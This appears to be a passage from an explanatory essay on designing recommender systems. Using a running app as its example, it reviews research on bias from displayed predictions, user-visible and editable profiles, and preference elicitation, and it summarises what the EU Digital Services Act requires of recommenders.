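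Some things are better left unrecorded, such as whom she runs with. To record that, the app would have to collect data about her sister, who may never have installed it, and it could then start ranking her running companions. The company could still detect a change in how she feels about those runs by occasionally asking her an open question, provided it keeps the answers out of training.

### How to display a prediction

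Showing people a predicted rating pulls their own rating toward it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), tested whether changing how the prediction is displayed would weaken this effect. They predicted how much each participant would like various jokes, then raised some predictions and lowered others, each by one star. Participants saw the predictions in one of seven formats and rated the jokes.

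The table shows the gap between ratings given after raised predictions and those given after lowered ones, adjusted for the original predictions. A gap of zero would mean no bias, and a gap of two stars would mean ratings moved as far as the predictions did.

| How the prediction appeared | Gap in ratings (stars) |
|---|---|
| Exact number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
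| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Only two possible values | 0.45 |

The vague graphic reduced the gap by about 40% compared with the exact number, and the two-value display reduced it by about 44%. These were the only formats that differed reliably from the exact number once the researchers had allowed for differences between participants. Making the number less precise barely helped. These results don't support Bockstedt's claim, in the Emory University business school article *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, that less specific numbers considerably reduce the bias. A designer who wants less bias should use one of those two formats instead of rounding the number.

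The answer format matters too. In a second experiment, people saw a prediction as a number or a graphic and answered in one of the same two formats. When the formats matched, the gap was 0.79 stars for numbers and 0.70 for graphics. When they differed, it was 0.55 for people who saw a number and 0.49 for people who saw a graphic. This time, showing the prediction as a graphic rather than a number made no reliable difference, so the evidence for asking for answers in a different format from the prediction is firmer than the evidence for using graphics.

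No format for showing predicted ratings removed the bias. In a later overview, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues report that recommendation lists without ratings caused no discernible bias. Showing other users' average rating instead of a personal prediction biases people about as much.

Removing the prediction also removes information. A runner choosing among two hundred routes may want to know which ones the app expects her to like, though she can infer much of that from a short list. The overview does not establish whether people can use a prediction to choose something and then ignore it when they rate their choice. According to the overview, few researchers have checked whether the bias lasts even a day. A better display should give the company less biased ratings, but nobody has shown that it protects people's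 tastes.

### Whether to show people their profile

If the runner can see the label "speed runner", she can object to it, but she may also start to believe it. Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues (2022), in *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts*, call this a trade-off between transparency and autonomy. The employees in Shang and colleagues' study could dispute their profiles because they could see them, but the ads that Summers, Smith and Reczek studied changed people's self-image only if those people knew the ads were targeted.

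Engelmann and colleagues asked 368 American social media users to imagine that a platform kept a profile of them. Almost all (96.6%) wanted access to it, and 90.2% thought the platform should let them correct errors, but only 60.2% said they would be motivated to do so. Just 21.5% expected that seeing the profile would make them re-evaluate who they were. This is weak evidence that seeing a profile rarely has that effect, because people can misjudge such effects, as Etkin's respondents apparently did with step counts.

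Hiding the label wouldn't stop the app from suggesting fast, flat roads, so the company has to decide about use as well as display. How visible an entry should be depends on what it contains and how the company uses it:

- **Show by default** the facts and instructions that the user supplied, such as a knee injury or a wish to avoid unlit paths. Also show anything that affects what she pays or how other people see her. Errors here can be costly, and she can't correct them if she doesn't know about them.
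- **Show on request** what the system has inferred about her tastes, with the evidence and the date. The wording should describe her choices and not her character. "You took the faster route on eight of your last ten runs" is easier to check than "speed runner", and easier to disown.
- **Hide** guesses that are unreliable or very sensitive, such as a guess about her mental health, and stop using them as well. If the company isn't willing to show her a guess, it shouldn't choose her routes by it.

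A recommender can still help people discover something about themselves under these rules, as Netflix and Spotify helped Ellie House without printing a label.

If the company shows inferences only on request, many errors will stay uncorrected, since four in ten of Engelmann and colleagues' respondents didn't say they would be motivated to fix them. The company therefore shouldn't treat an inference as accurate just because nobody has changed it.

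### Letting people correct the system

Wojtowicz and colleagues let people edit what a model had inferred about them. Their experiments had 450 participants for moral dilemmas and 449 for films. Each person made 20 choices. After every choice, some saw three inferences in plain language, which they could either keep or remove. Others could move each inference along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The model then found the weights θ that minimised

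Bradley–Terry penalty + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ̄ is the set of weights that the person's edits imply, λ sets the penalty on extreme weights, and μ determines how much the edits count. If μ is zero, the edits have no effect.

Keeping or removing inferences made predictions 4.5 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas but had no detectable benefit for films (−0.7 points). The five-step scale improved accuracy by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

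In all four cases, people preferred the summary that reflected their edits, even for films, where keeping or removing inferences hadn't improved the predictions. So people's approval of a profile isn't enough to show that it is accurate. The researchers also tested the model on choices from the same session as the edits, so some of the extra accuracy may have come from people making choices that fitted the statements they had just approved.

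Before people can correct a profile, they need some idea of what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered questions from an AI interviewer about the feed's purpose, topics and tone. The others wrote a second description after reading instructions that covered similar points. Everyone compared the feeds built from their two descriptions.

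Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the feed from their first attempt, and 23% had no preference. The written instructions helped little, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. The interview helped more because the interviewer could ask about missing details. One participant wanted news about "my community", and when the interviewer asked where that was, the participant said northeast Ohio. The new feed had more local news and fewer irrelevant weather alerts.

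Extra detail could also make a feed worse. Some people found theirs repetitive, and one Star Wars fan got posts that had nothing to do with Star Wars. The interviewer asked how important each answer was but had no information about which posts were available, so people could ask for combinations that hardly existed. Popowski and colleagues recommend showing concrete examples, letting people mark an answer as tentative, and letting them revise it, ideally after they have seen the feed.

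They also think suggestions help form preferences. Participants often repeated the interviewer's examples, sometimes copying and pasting them. People who had been interviewed also rated posts in their original feed lower than the other group rated theirs. The interview may have made them more demanding, or the original feed may have looked worse beside the new one.

Kim and colleagues found more signs of this with "elicitive interfaces", which an AI model generates with built-in questions and alternatives. Twelve people used them for three tasks each, and together acted on 139 of the 330 prompts they saw. They said that 63% of the preferences they rated had emerged only when they saw the prompt, rather than already being on their mind. In 79% of their responses to prompts, they picked an alternative the system had offered. The study had no comparison group without prompts, so we can't tell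 how many of these preferences people would have reached by themselves.

People's choices didn't seem to carry over from one page to the next, either. One participant chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for the next. Kim and colleagues compared only six pairs of choices, but found no sign that people reused the same forms. A designer would probably be wrong to store the calendar as that participant's lasting preference.

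People can also examine what a system might infer from their past behaviour. *Algorithmic Mirror* (Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, 2025) turned the viewing histories of 14 daily YouTube users into topic maps, with a language model's summary of their interests and a slider for moving through the years. Nine found the inferences accurate, and 12 reflected on whether their viewing matched their goals. One was surprised by how much time they had spent on "things I didn't really want to watch". Another asked whether the map had changed because of them or because of the algorithm, which can't be determined from a viewing history. A researcher was there to prompt reflection during the hour-long sessions.

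None of these four projects measured whether people's preferences for films, posts or videos lasted. Three of them studied single sessions. Kim and colleagues followed three people for three or four days, but studied how they preferred the system to ask them questions. Some of those preferences settled quickly, and all three people liked the idea of adjusting them with sliders.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

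The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires some of this openness. Article 27 covers online platforms in general, except those run by small firms. The DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains that a platform's terms and conditions must describe in plain language the main parameters of its recommender and any options for changing them. The platform must also explain why some criteria count more than others. If it offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the site that shows the ranking.

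Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines (Verfassungsblog, 2023). They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about a person. Neither article requires a company to let people edit individual inferences. Both articles concern recommenders, so they don't cover a pace figure on a screen, however much it affects the runner.

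### Redesigning the running app

The new version of the app first asks the runner what she hopes to get out of running and gives her a blank box for her answer. It asks before showing her any categories, because she might otherwise borrow her answer from them. It then shows her three very different routes and asks which appeals to her, with "not sure" as an option. It treats her answers as tentative and asks again after a month, when she will have tried more routes.

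The common list has four dimensions: pace, scenery, hills and quiet. The app uses maps to estimate scenery by how much of a route runs beside water or trees. This crude estimate would rate a dull reservoir above a lively market street, so her own comments override it. She can add a dimension and remove any of the four. The app doesn't record her mood or her companions.

The app shows a runner her pace only if she asks for it, for example when training for a race. Etkin's results suggest that a count suits people with a target better than people doing something for fun. The setting is on a separate page rather than a button beside every run, since most people look at a number when they can. It switches off after the race unless she renews it, which gives her a natural moment to drop the goal, as a player does at the end of a game.

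Each morning the app suggests three routes in random order, with a map and a short description but no predicted rating, so she has no score to copy. It picks a small share of the suggestions at random so that she sometimes sees hills and the company can separate her tastes from the effects of its own selection. Once a week it asks whether she would choose one of her recent runs again. She can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", or write a comment. A question after every run might make running feel like work, and she would probably start to ignore it. In Kim and colleagues' study, people acted on 24% of prompts the first time they saw them but only 13% to 15% of prompts they were shown again.

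The "speed runner" label is gone. A "Why these routes?" link beside the suggestions opens a page listing what the app has inferred, with dates and evidence. Next to "You took the faster route on eight of your last ten runs", she can choose "keep using this", "ignore this" or "this month only". The last option is for temporary changes such as her club's speed challenge, which the old app could have mistaken for a new taste. If she does nothing, the entry stays marked as unconfirmed.

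Her comments may still conflict with her runs. Suppose her runs imply a weight of 0.76 on pace, but her comments imply 0.3. Averaging the two would give 0.53, which may describe neither what she does nor what she wants. So the app shows her the conflict and asks which it should follow for the next few weeks.

The same page lets her turn personalisation off and sort routes by distance from her home. The company offers this even if it is too small for Article 38 to apply, because she may want suggestions that don't depend on her past runs. Sorting by distance still favours some kinds of route. If she lives among roads, she will mostly see roads, so she can also sort by hills or scenery.

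The redesign will probably reduce how much data the company collects and, if the TikTok study is a guide, how much customers use the product. Nobody has tested this combination of features, so the company should give the new version to a random half of new customers, leave the other half with the old one, and compare the two groups' choices between the organiser's two events.
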